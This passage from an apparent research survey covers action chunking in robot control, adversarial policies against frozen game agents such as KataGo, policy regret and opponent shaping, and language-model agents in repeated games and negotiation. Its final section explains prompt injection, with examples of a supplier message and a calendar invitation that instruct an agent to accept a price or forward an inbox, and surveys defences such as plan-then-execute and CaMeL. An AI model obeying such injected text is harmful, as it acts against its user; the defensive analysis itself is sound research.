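| Success over 20 trials | New look after 2 actions | After 4 | After 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pill, memory of 2 images | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| Pill, memory of 8 images | 90% | 80% | 60% |
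| Paper, memory of 2 images | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| Paper, memory of 8 images | 85% | 70% | 55% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials and could be off by 20 percentage points, but both tasks show the same pattern, as do four simulated ones. A longer memory, of 12 images, did slightly worse at the best setting, probably because the network needs more data to learn from longer histories.

Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, also found that people's actions depend on the past, but they doubt that the robot has to commit to a sequence of actions, or chunk. On 90 simulated tasks, the image from ten steps earlier predicted a person's action better than the current image did, partly because people take time to react. A network that chose one action at a time from an old image did as well as one that used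 chunks. This wasn't enough in some other tasks, but randomly varying the image's age at each step matched chunking in every setting they tried. They suggest that a network trained on chunks works like a group of slightly different predictors whose errors partly cancel.

Chunks can also help agents that learn from reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (Li, Zhou and Levine, 2025) gives two reasons, the first of which is better exploration. An agent that takes 25 random steps left or right typically ends up about 5 steps from where it started. If it instead picks a random direction five times and takes five steps each time, it typically ends up about 11 steps away, so it sees more of its surroundings.

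The second reason is that the agent learns faster which actions pay off in the long run. Reinforcement-learning systems often estimate a value Q, the total reward to expect after an action. Standard methods pass information about a distant reward back by one step per update. With chunks of h actions, the update is

Q(sₜ, aₜ … aₜ₊ₕ₋₁) ← rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γʰ⁻¹rₜ₊ₕ₋₁ + γʰQ(sₜ₊ₕ, next chunk)

where s is the state, r the reward and γ the discount factor. Information now travels h steps at once. Passing back several rewards without chunks gives biased estimates, because the later rewards came from old actions that the agent might no longer choose. Here those actions are part of what the agent is evaluating, so the bias disappears.

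### Adjusting chunks while the robot moves

Long chunks of actions hurt performance when something unexpected happens before the next observation. *Mamba-based Selective State Space Modeling Improves the Accuracy-Complexity Tradeoff of SmolVLA* (2026) reports a test of a small robot model on 40 standard simulated tasks in which nothing moves by itself. The model succeeded 75.9% of the time with a new observation after every action, 71.0% with chunks of 25 actions and 53.9% with chunks of 50.

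*What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a robot had to pick a red cube off a moving conveyor belt. The robot was controlled by a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which converts camera images and a written instruction into movements. When the robot executed ten actions and then stood still while the model computed the next chunk of actions, it succeeded in 20% of trials. When the model computed the next chunk during the movement, as in the real-time chunking of Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), success rose to between 60% and 75%.

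Observing the scene more often didn't always help. One version of the model did best with 5 actions between observations, and another, trained for longer, did best with 15. The second version barely moved at the start of each planned sequence of actions. If it observed again too soon, the scene had hardly changed, so it planned the same slow start and never got past it.

The best length also varies between tasks, so several methods choose it during execution. *Adaptive Action Chunking at Inference-time for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that cuts a chunk short when the model is uncertain about its next actions. This raised average success on the LIBERO benchmark from 94.1% to 95.0%. But on the conveyor belt, the same method never beat the best fixed length. Li, Han and colleagues explain that a model can be confident even when the cube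 is about to move away. It can also be uncertain because two ways of grasping the cube are equally good, in which case a new observation wouldn't help.

Predicting an action chunk's consequences seems more promising. *Policy-Aligned Predictive Verification for Adaptive VLA Action-Chunk Execution* (2026) describes a system that learns from task outcomes how much of each chunk to execute. On three real tasks, it succeeded 74.4% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the best fixed length, ten actions. It also made 13 plans per attempt instead of 37.

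Other systems keep the chunk but interrupt or correct it as it runs. *VLA-Corrector* (2026) monitors the camera images and stops the chunk if the robot persistently drifts from the expected course. The method in *Leave No Observation Behind* (Sendai, Alvarez and colleagues, 2025) corrects every action using the newest image. It held up better than real-time chunking as delays and chunks grew longer. This resembles Mayne's scheme for chemical plants, in which a slow planner sets a path and a fast feedback rule keeps the system close to it.

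### A frozen policy is a fixed target

Developers usually freeze a policy after training, so its rule no longer changes. The policy still responds to every move within a game, but an opponent can learn over many games, by trial and error, how to beat it. The same is true of sales software that cuts its price after every refusal. If neither the game nor the policy has any randomness, the opponent needs to find only one winning sequence of moves, which it can then repeat from memory, as the Brute does.

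Freezing a policy is harmless if it is an equilibrium policy in a two-player zero-sum game. In rock-paper-scissors, nobody can gain on average against a program that plays each move a third of the time. If the program plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each, an opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of games and loses 30%. In complex games, programs learn mostly by playing against themselves. They become strong in positions that come up in training but may be far from equilibrium elsewhere.

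In *Adversarial Policies* (2020), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained opponents against frozen policies that controlled simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner had to get past a blocker. The blocker learned to drop to the ground and wriggle, and the runner often fell over without being touched. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won nearly every time. The blocker could influence the runner through what the runner observed, just as an invented rival bid could influence a buyer that reads its messages.

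### Beating superhuman Go programs

Go is a harder test, because the best programs are far stronger than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). The attacker used the copy to predict KataGo's reply to each move it considered. The attacker won over 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it isn't good at Go in general.

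In the main attack, the attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of stones. KataGo's stones then form a ring, which the attacker gradually surrounds. KataGo does not respond to the danger until it is too late to save the ring, although a human player would see it. The attack also worked against other superhuman programs without further training, and people can learn it. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, won 14 of 15 games with it.

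KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from such games to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others by training a new attacker against each.

| Defence | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|
| Training on positions from known attacks | 91% |
| Several rounds of training against new attackers | 81% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

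Some of the defences stopped the attacks they had trained on, but none withstood the new attackers, most of which used variations on the ring attack. Each defended program was frozen again before the new attacker started to train, so it could not adapt to that attacker. An opponent that could experiment in only a few games would be much less likely to find such a weakness, unless it could practise on a copy of the program or had heard of the attack from someone else.

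### Measuring regret when the opponent reacts

Instead of staying frozen, an agent can keep learning while it plays. Researchers often judge such an agent by its regret, which is how much more it would have earned with the best single action in every round. Ordinary regret assumes that the opponent would still have made the same moves. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, pointed out that this makes little sense if the opponent reacts to the past. They proposed policy regret, which also takes into account how the opponent's moves would have changed:

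ordinary regret = max over a of Σ rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a) − Σ rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

policy regret = max over a of Σ rₜ(a, …, a) − Σ rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

Here rₜ is the reward in round t, which depends on all of the agent's actions so far. The two measures can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a trader exchanges parcels for 100 weeks with someone who plays tit for tat, and the payoffs are the same as in the earlier example.

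| The trader always sends | Total payoff | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty boxes | 104 | 0 | 196 |
| Goods | 300 | 200 | 0 |

A trader who always cheats gets 5 once and then 1 every week. Sending goods in return for the empty boxes she received would have earned her less, so her ordinary regret is zero. But if she had sent goods from the start, she would have received goods every week and earned 300. An algorithm that minimises ordinary regret can therefore learn to cheat for ever.

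Arora, Dekel and Tewari proved that no algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent with an unlimited memory. In the parcel exchange, for example, one possible partner sends goods until the trader cheats and only empty boxes after that, while another always sends goods. The trader can't tell them apart until she cheats. If she first cheats in week k of T, she loses about 2(T − k) against the unforgiving partner. Against the generous one, she has already lost about 2k by not cheating sooner. Whatever k is, at least one of these losses is about T or more, so her worst-case loss grows in proportion to the length of the game.

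A guarantee is possible if the opponent remembers only the last m rounds. The learner divides the game into blocks and repeats the same action throughout each block. The opponent soon forgets what came before the block, so the average reward in a block shows what the action earns once the opponent has adjusted to it. An ordinary learning algorithm then chooses the action for the next block.

Suppose that algorithm's ordinary regret over n rounds grows like √n. With blocks of length τ there are T/τ blocks, so the policy regret is roughly

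τ√(T/τ) + mT/τ

The agent's regret has two parts. The first is the algorithm's own regret multiplied by the block length, τ. The second comes from the rounds at the start of each block when the opponent is still reacting to the previous block's action. If τ is near T^(1/3), where T is the number of rounds, total regret grows like T^(2/3). Over a million rounds against an opponent with a short memory, the agent would use blocks of about 100 rounds, and its average regret would be around 0.01 per round, up to a constant factor. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2014) proved that no algorithm can do substantially better in general.

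The agent therefore has to behave predictably for a while to find out how the opponent responds. The guarantee compares the agent only with agents that repeat one action, not with the best policy. It also does not cover opponents that learn from the whole history, as in fictitious play.

### Training against many opponents

A developer can also try to find a policy's weaknesses before freezing it. Training only against the program's latest version may not reveal them. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always plays rock would learn to play paper, then scissors, then rock again, with each version beating the last but remaining easy to beat.

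*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes a training method that keeps old versions of a policy. The method measures how each version does against the others, computes an equilibrium mixture of them, trains a new policy to beat that mixture, and adds the new policy to the population. In rock-paper-scissors, if the method starts with rock, it adds paper and then scissors. The equilibrium mixture is then a third of each, which no new policy can beat.

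In larger games, the population can't contain every strategy, so the choice of opponents matters. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, trained in a league that included "exploiters", agents trained to find weaknesses in the main agents. By 2019 it ranked above 99.8% of active human players.

The difficulty of an opponent can also depend on the environment. The MAESTRO method in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) therefore selects opponents and environments together. In laser-tag and car-racing games, the hardest opponent on average and the hardest environment on average didn't always make the hardest pair. Samvelyan also searched for weaknesses in TiZero, a trained policy for simulated football, dividing the pitch into 160 zones by ball position and looking in each for starting situations where another policy would have done much better. The weaknesses found included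 mistakes with the offside rule.

### Learning that anticipates learning

Unlike these methods, the one introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (LOLA) by Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2018) lets an agent take into account how its play will change what the opponent learns. An ordinary learner changes its policy to improve its own result against the opponent's current policy. A LOLA learner also accounts for how its policy will affect the opponent's next learning step.

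A one-round version of the shared-gap game shows the effect. A contributes a and B contributes b, the gap that remains is x = 1 − a − b, and each agent's cost is x² plus the square of its own effort. The agents play many times and after each game change their efforts slightly to reduce their costs. With a learning rate η, B's next change is

Δb = 2η(x − b)

Each extra unit of effort by A reduces this change by 2η, because B learns to do less when A does more. Each unit less from B leaves A worse off by 2x, so A counts an extra loss of 2η · 2x = 4ηx per unit of its own effort. This is like the extra term in the feedback equilibrium, except that A anticipates B's reaction between games instead of within one. With η = 0.1, A stops adjusting when a = 0.8x, while an ordinary learner stops at a = x.

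| Cost to A and B after learning | B learns in the ordinary way | B uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| A learns in the ordinary way | 0.222 and 0.222 | 0.255 and 0.209 |
| A uses LOLA | 0.209 and 0.255 | 0.243 and 0.243 |

Each agent here benefits from anticipating the other's learning, but if both do it, both are worse off. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both tend to be better off when both do it. Foerster and colleagues found that two LOLA learners often arrive at tit for tat and cooperate, while two ordinary learners usually end up cheating each other. If A returns goods for goods more reliably, B's learning moves B towards sending goods, and LOLA includes this benefit in A's update.

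LOLA requires the opponent's policy and learning method, or estimates of them. It also assumes that the opponent is an ordinary learner, which is false when both sides use LOLA. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) showed that LOLA can therefore fail to settle even in simple games, and proposed a more stable version.

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, removed the need to know the opponent's learning rule. They treat a series of games as one long game in which each move is the choice of a policy for the next game. The agent learns by trial and error which policies lead the opponent to learn something useful to the agent. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two such agents learned to cooperate, but against an ordinary learner the agent learned extortion, in which the learner keeps cooperating on terms that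 favour the agent. The ordinary learner changes its policy after every game, but always by the same rule, which the agent learns to exploit.

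## How do language-model agents fare against counterparts that adapt?

A language model can adapt to a counterpart in two ways. Its developers can keep training it, which changes its weights (the numbers that determine its output), or it can read a record of earlier play while its weights stay the same. In experiments, other agents have learned to exploit both kinds of adaptation.

### Steering another model's learning

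In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) adapted the model-free method of Lu and colleagues to language models. They trained two copies of gemma-2-2b-it, an open-weight model with 2 billion parameters, to play repeated games by writing one token per move. One copy, the naive learner, received the rules and the last round, and updated its weights after every 20-round game to earn more per game. The other copy, the shaper, played five games between updates and was trained to earn more over all five. It also received a running count of each combination of moves. The shaper could therefore gain overall from a sacrifice in the first game that changed what the learner did in the fifth.

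The table shows the average payoff per round after training. Each trained pair played 100 games, and the shaper's results are averages over five training runs.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

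In this prisoner's dilemma, the players score 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat scores 4 and the other player scores 0. During training, the shaper first cooperated much less, then held its cooperation at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly until it was taking almost all of the payoff.

The learner could have guaranteed itself at least 1 per round by always cheating, so its 0.10 partly reflects poor learning. It may have failed to learn to cheat because it hardly ever tried cheating and so got little evidence of how well it scores. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, the learner could have averaged zero by choosing at random, but it lost nearly every round. The experiment shows that a small model with ordinary training is easy to steer, though a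 larger or better-trained model might not be.

To check whether the shaper won only because it had more information, the researchers gave the counts to one of two naive learners. This made no difference in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. In chicken, where each player does best by going straight while the other swerves, the better-informed learner got 2.60 and the other 1.38. But when they changed the letters that the other learner used for its moves, which changed its initial habits, the better-informed learner got 1.00 and the other 3.00. However, the counts in this control reset after every game, while the shaper's continued through all five, so the control doesn't show how much of the shaper's advantage came from its longer memory and how much from being trained on the total.

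Shaping can also help the other player. In the stag hunt, two players get 4 each if both hunt the stag, but a player who hunts it alone gets nothing. Nine in ten pairs of naive learners learned to hunt hares, while every pair with a shaper learned to hunt the stag. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma where the shaper's payoff from mutual cooperation was 6, the shaper taught the learner to cooperate, and the learner earned 2.86 per round instead of 1.

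Agents that adapt without changing their weights have a similar weakness. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained sequence models, which choose each action based on the history so far, against many different partners. The models learned to infer a partner's strategy during a game and respond to it. This left them open to extortion, because a partner could act so that their best response was to give in. When both agents could extort each other, training led them to cooperate, as it often does for two LOLA learners.

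### When rivals improve at the same time

When several agents in a market revise their strategies at once, an agent can tell little from its own profit about whether its latest revision was a good one. Suppose four agents bid in a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins and pays its bid, and each agent values the item at a different random amount between 0 and 1. One agent lowers its bid from 90% of its value to 85%. At the same time, its three rivals raise theirs from 50% to 75%, which is an improvement for each of them.

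| The agent's expected profit | Rivals bid 50% | Rivals bid 75% |
|---|---|---|
| The agent bids 90% | 0.041 | 0.029 |
| The agent bids 85% | 0.059 | 0.040 |

The new bid is better against either set of rivals, but the agent's profit falls from 0.041 to 0.040. An agent that judged the revision by that drop would go back to 90%.

The method in *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) instead compares bids within one column of such a table. Each agent's strategy is a short list of written rules that a language model follows when bidding. After every 20 auctions, the model proposes four revised lists for each agent. A program then runs each revised list and the current one through 64 simulated auctions, using the same item values and rivals for every list. It draws the rivals' rules from the last eight generations. An agent adopts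 a revision only if the revision's average profit exceeds the current list's by at least 0.005.

Using the same auctions for both lists removes much of the luck from the comparison. If X is the profit with the revised rules and Y the profit with the current ones, the variance of the average difference over m auctions is

[Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2Cov(X, Y)]/m

A high item value tends to raise both profits, so the covariance is positive. In the auction experiment, it halved the variance. Drawing rivals from several generations also makes it harder for a revision to pass just by exploiting the rivals' current behavior.

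Zhang and colleagues tested the selective method with four agents, all using the model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, over 15 generations and 20 runs. Agents in the comparison group revised their rules after reading a record of their own results. They adopted nearly every revision, about four per generation across the group, while the four selective agents together adopted fewer than one. In an auction with four equally informed bidders, the equilibrium is to bid 75% of one's value, and the agents' initial rules suggested bids of around 90%. At the end, the average distance from the equilibrium was 0.057 with the selective method and 0.133 without it. In a market where firms chose how much to produce without knowing each other's costs, the distances were 0.065 and 0.077.

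The selective agents also had far more evidence. By a conservative count, the method ran 1,280 simulated auctions per generation, while the comparison agents had only the 20 ordinary ones. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they would need to test the method without its adoption threshold to learn whether rejecting revisions caused the improvement.

It is also easy to bid well in the auction without observing one's rivals. If all three rivals bid a fixed share k of their values, an agent with value v that bids b has an expected profit of (v − b)(b/k)³, as long as b is no higher than k. The bid that maximizes this expression, b = 3v/4, doesn't depend on k. An agent that always bid 75% of its value would therefore respond perfectly to any rivals who bid a fixed share of 75% or more.

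### Bargaining with an opponent that remembers

Simultaneous learning also makes the results of *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) hard to interpret. Two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash bargained 20 times over an item that cost the seller 43 and was worth 63 to the buyer. Both could read the full record of their earlier negotiations. Each side received one of seven sets of instructions, such as to be cunning, insist on fairness or play tit for tat. In most of the 49 pairings, an agent earned about as much in the last five negotiations as in the first five.

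Liu and colleagues conclude that the models often fail to adapt. But each deal divides a fixed surplus of 20, so the split stays the same if both sides become better negotiators at the same rate. A flat result could therefore mean that neither agent learned or that both learned equally well.

Their main experiment comes closer to isolating one cause, because it changes only how the agent chooses a message and keeps its model and record of past negotiations the same. The opponent was again Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a full record of earlier play. The agent used Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 or Llama 3.3. It played as both buyer and seller in the price negotiation, and moved both first and second in a resource-trading game. This gives twelve comparisons with the same model's ordinary behavior, each averaged over ten runs. Extended reasoning has only eight, because Llama has no mode for it.

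| What the agent does before each message | Comparisons in which its average reward rose |
|---|---|
| Reasons at length | 4 of 8 |
| Drafts five messages and judges which is best | 9 of 12 |
| Imagines how each draft would turn out, within one long response | 9 of 12 |
| Drafts five messages without listing strategies, and plays each out against a model of the opponent | 9 of 12 |
| Lists five strategies, drafts a message for each, and plays each out against a model of the opponent | 12 of 12 |

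For the methods in the last two rows, another language model reads the record and imitates the opponent in a simulation of the rest of the negotiation. The agent then sends the draft that led to the best simulated result. Several of the gains were small relative to their margins of error, but the pattern suggests that extra computation helps more reliably when the agent uses it to predict the opponent's replies. All the agents had the same feedback and none fixed its offers in advance, so the experiment doesn't measure how much feedback helps.

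The paper also proves that no single strategy is best against every opponent. For any strategy, there is an opponent that makes a deal only if the agent opens with the exact wording that strategy is least likely to produce. Some adaptation is therefore necessary in principle, but few real suppliers behave like such an opponent.

Knowing what the other side wants isn't enough to get a better deal either. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car, with ten terms such as price, color and warranty. They ran 100 negotiations for each condition and scored each agent's result from 0 (its walk-away point) to 1 (its ideal deal). When only the seller received a summary of the buyer's priorities, the seller's average score fell from 0.446 to 0.402, the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719, and the share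 of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 22%.

The sellers' written reasoning usually identified the buyer's priorities correctly, but the sellers tended to give buyers what they wanted without getting something they valued in return. The final price depended much more on the first price anyone named than on how much the two agents cared about price. In a further test, the researchers told both agents to state before every offer what they would concede and what they wanted in return. When both sides knew each other's priorities, this raised the failure rate from 13% to 20% and didn't make the deals more efficient. Individual offers looked more strategic, but together they didn't form a plan that took the other side's replies into account.

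Extra rounds of bargaining can come from the same weakness. In the supply-chain negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents took 2.98 rounds on average to reach a result, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. The seller doesn't know which of two types of buyer it faces. In equilibrium its first offer would separate them, but sellers often opened with a quantity meant for both types and learned the buyer's type later. When buyers made the first offer, the two sides tended to settle the quantity early and then haggle over the price.

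*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) offers an explanation of what such agents lack. An agent that predicts only the other side's next move and picks its best reply to it shouldn't be able to sustain cooperation. In the weekly parcel exchange, such an agent would always send an empty box, because cooperation benefits it only through its effect on later parcels. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, agents that infer each other's strategies and compare whole future courses of play eventually act as they would in a Nash equilibrium.

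### Opponents that react but don't learn

Many experiments on adaptive language-model agents use opponents that follow a fixed program. In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games*, Nair and Karim (2026) had a squad of five computer-controlled fighters attack one stronger opponent. The fighters had learned how to move through reinforcement learning. In one version, the language model Mistral 7B also read a short description of the fight every five seconds and chose one of four tactics: surround, attack, flank or retreat. Each version fought each of three scripted opponents 100 times, for 600 fights in total. Fights that lasted two minutes counted as neither a win nor a loss.

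| Opponent | Squad's wins, without and with the language model | Squad's losses, without and with the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Charges at the nearest fighter | 8% and 8% | 90% and 84% |
| Keeps its distance | 90% and 93% | 1% and 3% |
| Switches between tactics | 11% and 24% | 29% and 14% |

The squad gained most against the opponent that changed its behavior during the fight, but revising the plan may not explain the gain. Mistral chose "surround" in 83.8% of its 2,430 decisions, and about equally often against all three opponents. It was told each side's health, the distance between them and whether the opponent was moving, but not how the opponent was fighting. The log contains only about one decision for every ten seconds of fighting, so the model may often have missed its schedule of one decision every five seconds.

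The two squads had also trained differently. Only the squad with the language model had practised the four tactics, with extra reward for carrying them out. It might have done just as well with a permanent order to surround the opponent, and Nair and Karim propose testing this next.

Other agents keep their strategy during a game and revise it afterwards. *Agents of Change* (Belle, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) tested such an agent in Settlers of Catan, a board game in which players gather and trade resources to reach ten points. The opponent was a program that searches two moves ahead and doesn't learn. A language model played five games on a small board, then studied the results, searched the web and rewrote its instructions. After ten such rounds, the model played ten games on the full board using the instructions that had scored best.

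| Model | Average points with the initial instructions | Average points with the best revised instructions | Wins after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 3.7 | 7.2 | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 4.4 | 1 of 10 |
| Mistral Large | 3.6 | 3.7 | 0 of 10 |

None of the models won a game with the initial instructions. Claude's gain is large, but the process gave it both ten attempts at writing instructions and feedback on each. A test could separate these effects by letting the model write ten sets of instructions without seeing any results and again keeping the best. The web searches may also have supplied good strategies unrelated to the opponent. Belle and colleagues also built a system that rewrote its own program code, but its results are unclear because its average score with Claude is 2.8 points in the main results and 6.1 in the appendix.

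Diplomacy, a board game about alliances between seven European powers, seems ideal for studying counterparts that adapt, because players negotiate before every move. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), each language model plays France in 20 matches against six copies of a smaller model, Devstral-Small, and larger models tend to score higher. *DipLLM* (2025) describes a model that was fine-tuned for a version without negotiation and won 22.3% of its games against six copies of an opposing agent. If all seven players were equally good, each would win at most one game in seven on average, or 14.3%. The usual tests, including these two, rank players by their overall results, so a model that scores higher may simply know the game better without being better at adapting to its opponents.

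### A test that would separate the explanations

An experiment to measure the value of feedback would have to give the same model different chances to revise its actions. Upreti and colleagues distinguish revision within a session from a fixed policy and from learning only between sessions. A good test would also separate these, by varying how much the agent can revise its actions within a game and giving every version the same record of earlier games, or none.

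The model would play a game of perhaps 20 rounds in three ways. With a fixed plan, it writes all its moves at the start. With periodic re-planning, it observes the state of the game every five rounds and writes its next five moves. With full feedback, it observes the state before every move. Each version would play against three opponents: one that follows a fixed rule, one that revises its strategy after every game, and one that knows which version it faces and computes its best reply before the game starts.

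All versions need the same token budget, which the fixed-plan agent can spend before its first move. Equal budgets may not make the comparison fair, because thinking in several short stretches could work better than thinking once at length. The test therefore also needs an agent that rewrites its remaining moves every five rounds without seeing anything new. If this agent does as well as the ordinary re-planner, the benefit came from the extra rounds of computation. A tool for simulating the opponent, like the one in the bargaining experiments, should be available to every version or to none.

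The shared-gap game shows why all three opponents are necessary. Suppose that, between the two rounds, a random disturbance with s = 0.2 changes the gap. A can follow the plan of contributing 1/5 in each round, re-plan after the first round, or use the feedback policy that starts with 2/13. B either contributes 1/5 in each round whatever happens, or observes the gap and plays its best reply to A's design.

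| A's expected cost | B follows a fixed plan | B knows A's design and gives its best reply |
|---|---|---|
| A follows a fixed plan | 0.160 | 0.130 |
| A re-plans | 0.142 | 0.144 |
| A uses the feedback policy | 0.146 | 0.139 |

The fixed plan is the worst design against a B that doesn't respond and the best against a B that anticipates A. If B learns, the results would start close to the left-hand column and, if it learns well, end close to the right-hand one. Researchers who ran only a few games could therefore conclude that A should respond to the gap, but with more games between the same agents they could conclude that it shouldn't.

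The anticipating opponent should also play against each version of the agent without being told which one it faces. In the shared-gap game, observing the gap harms A only because B holds back when it knows A is observing. If the full-feedback version does worse only when the opponent has been told, the harm comes from the opponent's expectations rather than from how the agent uses its observations.

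Recording what the agent intends before each observation would help. In the games of *When Agents Lie* (2026), every agent writes a private plan, announces a move, and makes its final choice after reading the others' announcements. Comparing the plan with the final choice shows when an agent changed course after receiving new information. In the combat game, such a record would have shown how rarely the tactics changed. The written plan may not determine the agent's choice, though, so the comparison is more convincing if the agent's moves also change when researchers change what it observes.

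The number of games an experiment needs depends heavily on whether the fixed-plan and re-planning versions of A face the same disturbances. If B follows its fixed plan and the disturbance is w, A's cost is 0.12 + 0.4w + w² with a fixed plan and 0.12 + 0.4w + (5/9)w² with re-planning. Most of the variation comes from 0.4w, which is the same in both. With separate disturbances for each version, an experiment would need roughly 420 games per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If both versions faced the same disturbances, as in the paired auctions, about 20 would be enough. Language models don't follow their rules exactly, so a real experiment would need more games. A learning opponent also carries its experience from one game to the next, so its games aren't independent, and the researchers would have to repeat the whole series with a new opponent each time.

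## What if the counterpart can tamper with what the agent reads?

In most of the games so far, a counterpart could influence an agent only by making moves, and the agent responded by its own rule. A language-model agent is more exposed because its observations arrive as text, which can change the rule as well as the response. A supplier's reply to the chair buyer might include a price, along with a sentence instructing any software that reads it to accept whatever the supplier asks. The model receives that sentence in the same text as its user's instructions and can't reliably tell which to follow.

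Tampering with what an agent reads to change what it does is called prompt injection. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an attack in which malicious text placed in the content a model processes makes the model do things its user didn't intend. The text can be in an email, a web page, a file or a tool's output, so the attacker needn't be the party the agent is dealing with.

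Feedback makes the attack possible because any observation that can change the agent's next action gives whoever writes it some control over that action. An agent that reads nothing after its user's request can't be manipulated this way, but it also can't accept the supplier's €78 offer.

Developers can train models to ignore injected instructions, or filter out suspicious text. Both help, but neither is guaranteed to work. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites work in which attackers got past twelve recent defences by adapting to each one. Most of those defences had been reported to stop almost all attacks. Like the frozen Go programs, a fixed defence is vulnerable because attackers can study it before they act. Other designs therefore limit what the agent can do even if its model obeys the attacker.

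### Planning before reading

In the plan-then-execute pattern, the agent chooses all its tool calls before it reads any outside text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate it with an assistant that can use its user's email and calendar:

1. The user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to the user's boss, John Doe.
2. The model writes a plan with two tool calls, which are to read today's calendar and to send an email to John Doe's address.
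3. A program runs the first call. The calendar may contain outside text, such as the title of an invitation from a stranger.
4. The model writes the body of the email from the calendar entries.
5. The program sends the email to the address in the plan and stops.

An instruction in the stranger's invitation to forward the user's inbox may fool the model completely, but the program still won't forward it. The program runs only the calls in the plan, and forwarding the inbox isn't one of them. Security engineers call this control-flow integrity.

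The body of the email remains open to attack. The invitation could make the model leave out a meeting, invent one or add a dangerous link, and John Doe would receive the result from an address he trusts. The assistant follows an open-loop plan to choose its tools and recipient, but it still uses feedback to write the message. The pattern also doesn't protect against malicious text that the user pastes into the original request, because the model reads that text before it plans.

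*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends further safeguards for this reason. At each step, the program should give the model only the tool that step needs. It should also check that tool results have the expected format, and pause for a person's approval before risky actions such as payments.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare six patterns, which differ in how much the agent's later behavior can depend on untrusted text.

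| Pattern | How it works | What untrusted text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing the agent does after its choice |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes the tool calls before it reads outside text | The contents of the planned calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about that one document |
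| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools but never reads outside text, and a second model reads it but has no tools | The values that the second model returns |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and other models | The values that the program handles |
| Context minimization | The system deletes the user's request once the model has turned it into, say, a database query | The query, but not the wording of the later reply |

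The map-reduce pattern suits an agent that searches a folder for invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A malicious file can trick the model that reads it into marking it as an invoice, but can't affect how the agent treats other files. The file's author could have achieved the same result by putting a real invoice in the folder.

### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind released in 2025, is a code-then-execute system that also tracks where each piece of data came from. As *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes it, a "privileged" model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. To get information from outside text, the program calls a "quarantined" model that has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its sources and with who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy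 checks the tags and allows or refuses the call.

Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in a chat channel and send him a document. A malicious post could make the quarantined model return someone else's address. A plain plan-then-execute agent would send the document to that address, since sending it was part of the plan. In CaMeL, the tags show that the address came from a channel where outsiders can post, so a policy can block the call.

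The protection depends on what the policy restricts. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) discusses a CaMeL policy that allows payments only if the recipient's details come from the user. This policy would block a user's request to pay a bill that arrived by email. But if the user asks the agent to pay Joe back for some flowers and the agent looks up the price online, a malicious page could inflate the amount, because the policy doesn't restrict it.

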